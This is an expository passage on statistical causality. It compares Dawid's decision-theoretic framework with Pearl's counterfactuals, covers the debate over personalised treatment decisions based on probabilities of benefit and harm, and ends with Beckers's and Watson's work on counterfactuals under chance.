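Dawid replaces potential outcomes with decision theory. Suppose a headache lasts either half an hour or three hours, and you think it has an 80% chance of being short if you take aspirin and a 30% chance if you don't. The expected length is 60 minutes with aspirin and 135 without, so aspirin is the better choice if only the length matters. You need only a probability distribution for each action and a measure of how bad each outcome is, not knowledge of how this particular headache would go under both actions. Dawid calls these distributions hypothetical rather than counterfactual because, before you act, neither contradicts any fact.

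The harder problem is getting the distributions from data on people who chose for themselves. Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, adds a label F to show where an outcome comes from:

- F = 1: someone imposes the treatment.
- F = 0: someone imposes the alternative.
- F = ∅: nobody intervenes, and people or nature decide.

F isn't random and has no probabilities. It only says which situation we are describing. If T is the treatment a person actually gets and Y is the outcome, we can use the records directly when

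Y ⊥ F | T

This means that once we know the treatment, it makes no difference to the chances of each outcome whether somebody imposed it. It does the same work as ignorability, without potential outcomes. The gardener's lawn shows when it holds:

| What happens | Chance of wet ground when nobody intervenes | Chance of wet ground when someone imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 1 | 0.58 |
| No umbrellas | 0.4 | 0.58 |
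| No rain, if the timer ignores the weather | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| No rain, if someone unplugs the timer when the forecast predicts rain | 0.4 | 0.28 |

In the notes, umbrellas are associated with wet ground, but the probability of wet ground is 0.58 whether umbrellas are imposed or banned, so they have no effect on it. The condition fails for umbrellas, and it holds for the absence of rain only if the timer's setting does not depend on the weather.

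Dawid treats instruments such as the draft lottery in the same way. He assumes, among other things, that the lottery numbers and the men's hidden characteristics would have the same distribution whether the men decided for themselves or somebody else decided who served. He also assumes that, given those characteristics and whether a man served, his earnings don't depend on who made the decision.

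### Pearl's reply

In *Comment*, a reply printed with Dawid's 2000 paper, Pearl argues that counterfactuals are ordinary scientific claims. Ohm's law implies that if the current through a resistor had been twice as large, the voltage would also have been twice as large. Nobody can measure the same resistor at the same moment with two different currents, but engineers test the law all the time.

Pearl admits that a pair of potential outcomes looks "horridly fatalistic" if it depends only on who the patient is. But he takes the background variables to include everything that might affect the outcome, including what happens after the treatment. An infection the patient catches a week after taking the drug is then part of the background, so her outcome isn't already fixed when she takes it. This answers the objection but still assumes that the treatment and the background variables together fully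 determine the outcome.

He also argues, against Dawid, that an assumption about counterfactuals is either harmless, because it makes no practical difference, or testable, because we can see whether decisions based on it turn out well. For example, if aspirin cured your last headache, it should be more likely than average to help with the next one. A researcher could check this by following people through many headaches.

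If each patient responds the same way every time, we can learn how the drug affects individuals by giving it to them in one episode of illness and not in the next. In the trial with 50% recovery, the same people will recover both times if the drug does nothing. If it cures half and harms half, those who recover with it will be the ones who don't recover without it. But we can't do this when the outcome is death. And if recovery is partly a matter of chance each time, repeated episodes will let us estimate a patient's chances with and without the drug, but not what would have happened in one particular episode under the other treatment.

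Pearl compares Dawid's restriction to banning division in case somebody divides by zero. He challenged Dawid to express the backward-looking aspirin question without counterfactuals. In symbols, the question is P(Y(0) = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0), where X = 1 means taking aspirin and Y = 1 means still having the headache. This expression involves both what happened with the aspirin and what would have happened without it, but the hypothetical distributions describe only one action at a time. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, lists what the restriction excludes, including the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency and much of the work on how an effect divides between routes. So Dawid's approach cannot be used to ask whether the drug killed Mr A, or how many of the patients who died would have lived without it.

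Dawid largely accepts this. In 2024 he wrote that potential outcomes are inessential for questions about interventions but "seem unavoidable" for questions about what would have happened in a particular case. He adds that most current uses of potential outcomes concern interventions. That seems right about most drug trials, but courts ask about particular cases, so they still need the potential outcomes he hoped to avoid.

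Pearl also argues that Dawid needs causal knowledge even for interventions. The gardener can't tell from the notes alone that the chance of wet ground would change if someone imposed umbrellas. The gardener has to know already that people carry umbrellas because of the rain. Pearl says he used a label like F in the early 1990s but dropped it because he found it easier to read what he needed from a causal graph. After 37 years of working with lists of independence conditions, he still can't tell by looking whether he has left something out. Dawid agrees that patterns in the observed data aren't enough and that someone has to justify the link between observed and imposed treatments. They disagree about whether to express that knowledge as arrows or as independence conditions.

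### "Would be cured" or "would not be cured"

Potential outcomes also rely on a principle of logic called conditional excluded middle. For any patient, either "she would be cured if she took the drug" or "she would not be cured if she took the drug" has to be true. Stalnaker accepted this principle and Lewis denied it.

Lewis's side can argue that if a patient would have an 80% chance of being cured if treated, it isn't true that she would be cured, because she might not be, and it isn't true that she wouldn't be, because she might. Lin points out that Dawid's objection to potential outcomes closely resembles this argument, though statisticians and philosophers seem to have debated it separately.

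Lin then turns Pearl's defence into an argument for the principle. The philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that we should believe in numbers because our best science can't do without them. Likewise, the argument goes, we should accept conditional excluded middle because our best theory of causal inference in medicine and social science can't do without it. The work that earned the 2021 Nobel Prize in Economics assumes it, and researchers have kept it for more than twenty years despite Dawid's objection.

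The draft lottery example relies on the principle. We assumed that there were no defiers, then subtracted the percentages of always-takers and never-takers from 100% to find that 16% of the men were compliers. This works only if every man belongs to one of the four types, which requires there to be a fact about what each man would have done with a different lottery number.

Lin avoids this by replacing facts about what people would do with facts about their chances. In the earlier comparison, each person had one face-down card for each possible situation. Now each person has a shuffled deck for each situation, and a card is drawn when the situation arises. A man might have a 40% chance of serving if eligible for the draft and a 10% chance if not. Lin calls this difference of 30 percentage points the man's degree of compliance. The effect of a treatment on a person is the difference it makes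 to that person's chance of a cure or, in the draft example, to a man's expected earnings.

Lin proves that, provided eligibility doesn't lower anyone's chance of serving, the standard formula gives an average effect weighted by how much eligibility raises each person's chance of serving, rather than the average effect on compliers. A man whose chance rises from 10% to 40% counts three times as much as one whose chance rises from 10% to 20%. So economists can do the same calculations without the principle, but they have to interpret the result differently. The loss of about $4,000 a year might not be the average for a distinct 16% of men. If eligibility raised every man's chance of serving from 19% to 35%, it would be the average loss from serving across all of them.

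This shows that the principle is optional but doesn't show that it is false, and Lin notes that Stalnaker's defenders can accept such chances and keep the principle. Lin's version also still includes counterfactuals, namely claims about the chance a man would have had of serving if his number had been different.

### A drug that men and women should treat differently?

Dawid's restriction would matter little outside the courts if potential outcomes never affected decisions. Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that they do, using an imaginary drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, about 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, an average effect of about 28 percentage points. The figures are almost the same for men and women.

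They also have records of patients who chose for themselves. When they combine these with the trial, using Tian and Pearl's limits, they find that the drug never kills a woman who would otherwise have lived, but does kill 21% of men. For the men, we can reconstruct the reasoning:

| | Men who would choose the drug (70%) | Men who would avoid it (30%) | All men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive with the drug | 70% | 0% | 49% |
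| Survive without it | 0% | 70% | 21% |

In the records, 49% of all men took the drug and survived. The trial shows that 49% would survive if every man took it, so none of the men who avoided the drug would have survived on it. By the same argument, none of those who chose it would have survived without it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%, and the other 30% die either way.

Mueller and Pearl conclude that doctors should consider the probabilities of benefit and harm as well as the average effect. One possible rule is to treat patients only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. Under this rule, women would get the drug but men would not, because men's 49% probability of benefit is less than three times their 21% probability of harm.

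Dawid and the statistician Stephen Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". They point out in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) that withholding the drug from men cuts their survival from 49% to 21%, which means 280 more deaths per 1,000 men. Sarvet and Stensrud likewise conclude in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) that when the outcome is death, basing decisions on counterfactual harm generally leads to more deaths.

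The critics also object to treating "no drug" as the default. If a doctor harms a man by giving him a drug that kills him, it isn't obvious why withholding a drug that would have saved a man doesn't harm him too. If giving the drug were the default, withholding it would harm 49% of men.

Mueller and Pearl replied to Sarvet and Stensrud that a counterfactual approach is "vital" for good decisions, and compared its role to that of imaginary numbers in engineering. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) answer that Mueller and Pearl compared the two approaches unfairly, because they used the records to calculate harm but not to calculate average effects. The records show what men would choose, and a doctor can ask a man this before treating him. As the table shows, the drug raises survival by 70 percentage points among men who would choose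 it and lowers it by 70 points among the others. If doctors give it only to men who want it, 70% of men survive, which is better than treating all of them or none.

A trial could measure both of these effects if the researchers asked each man about his preference before the lottery. Nobody would need to know how the same man would have fared both with and without the treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that whenever data from a trial and records together show that a treatment must harm someone in the counterfactual sense, the same data show that it lowers average survival either among people who would choose it or among people who wouldn't.

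The theorem is about whether the data prove that any harm occurs, not how much harm there is or how much weight a doctor should give it. Suppose one drug saves 28% of patients and kills nobody, while another saves 49% and kills 21%, and nobody can predict which patients either drug will save or kill. Survival is the same with both. Someone who thinks killing a patient is worse than letting one die will prefer the first drug, and needs counterfactuals to explain why, while someone who cares only about how many people survive will see no difference. So whether decisions need counterfactuals depends partly on ethics.

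Dawid and Senn also make the practical objection that the data fix the exact probability of harm only in what they call "a most unusual state of affairs". In this example, the data fix it only because the drug was certain to kill every man who would have avoided it. Watson and Beckers reply that a doctor needs only an upper limit. The probability of benefit exceeds the probability of harm by the average effect, 28 points, so benefit is more than three times as likely as harm whenever the probability of harm is below 14%. In one of Dawid and Senn's examples, the data don't fix the probability of harm but do keep it below about 12%, which is enough to justify treatment. The trial data alone wouldn't justify it, because they allow any probability of harm from 0% to 21%.

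### When the outcome is left to chance

Most calculations of the probability of necessity assume that each person's outcome under each treatment is already fixed. Pearl justifies this assumption by adding hidden variables until no randomness remains. Beckers agrees with Dawid that such variables may not exist, but with Pearl that counterfactuals can still have definite probabilities.

Beckers argues that chance can remain even in a fully deterministic world. Suppose the most detailed possible description of a system has three states, A, B and C, which lead to outcomes 1, 2 and 3. A model records only whether the state is A. If it isn't, the outcome is 2 or 3, and the model has to treat which one occurs as chance. Adding a variable that decides between 2 and 3 doesn't solve this, because Beckers requires that any value of one variable can occur with any value of another. The new variable could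 then take either value when the state is A, which would divide A into two kinds, and we assumed that A had no further detail.

For such cases, he proposes that we work out what would have happened by keeping the actual outcome of every variable whose causes would have been the same. For variables whose causes would have been different, we use the ordinary probabilities. This rule gives the right answer for Edgington's coin, which still lands heads because a bet doesn't affect a fair toss.

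The 99% given earlier for the chemical that raises the risk of an illness from 1% to 3% comes from the same rule. Removing the exposure changes one of the causes of the illness, so if there are no hidden differences between people, the risk returns to the ordinary 1%.

Beckers cites an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil that makes this more intuitive. Someone playing Russian roulette can choose a gun with six chambers or one with seven, each with a single bullet. They choose the six-chamber gun, spin and die. With the other gun, a separate spin would have decided the result, so they would have had a 6/7 chance of surviving. From the death rates alone, we could say only that this probability was at least 1/7.

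But the result also shows that a probability of necessity may carry little information about the cause. In the chemical example, the 3% doesn't enter into the calculation. If the chemical lowered people's risk from 3% to 1%, an exposed person who fell ill would have had a 97% chance of staying well without it. A court that relied on this number would hold a manufacturer responsible for an illness that its product makes less likely. The single aeroplane flight that rearranges the weather raises the same difficulty.

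Dawid had briefly suggested in 2000 that if a model includes every relevant cause, we should treat the outcomes under different actions as independent. James Robins and Sander Greenland made the same assumption in their reply to him. Beckers's rule in effect develops this assumption, and he describes the rule as a compromise. He admits that the independence is a formal device with no counterpart in reality, justified only if the model includes every relevant cause. Such a model is realistic for a computer program or a manufacturing process that people have designed, but rarely for a patient.

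If the model might leave something out, allowing for chance doesn't narrow the range of possible answers. Watson and Beckers proved that without further assumptions, the limits are the same as in deterministic models. This is because a person with a settled response is someone whose chances are 0% or 100%, and we can imitate any mixture of chances with a suitable mixture of settled responses. For the chemical, 0.99 is then only one value in the range from 2/3 to 1.

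Chance does allow new assumptions, such as that nobody's chances are very close to 0% or 100%. Watson and Beckers tried this on a model they had fitted to 48,842 records of people's age, education and income. They hid age, a common cause of education and income, and asked how likely it was that people with a degree and a high income would not have had that income without the degree. The range of possible answers was 34 percentage points wide without the assumption, and 7 points wide when they assumed that every hidden chance was between about 12% and 88%. They could choose those limits because they had built the model. They warn that real people differ in more ways than age, so the true limits are probably closer to 0% and 100%, and that a wrong guess at the limits can produce a range that excludes the right answer.

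Another assumption is that a treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery. Watson and Beckers apply it to a new version of Mueller and Pearl's drug, with the same trial but different records. The trial and records put the probability of harm between 0% and 16%, so it could be above or below the 14% threshold. The assumption lowers the upper limit to 11.5%, so the rule recommends treatment.

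A drug that never lowers anyone's chances could appear to harm up to 11.5% of patients because the calculation counts bad luck as harm. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without a pill. If the two outcomes are independent, 25% of patients would recover without the pill but not with it, and another 25% the other way round. Watson and Beckers recognise this and suggest using the figure for a useless treatment as a baseline when deciding how much harm to tolerate. But a doctor willing to assume that the drug never lowers anyone's chances already has a good reason to prescribe it, and doesn't need to calculate the harm.
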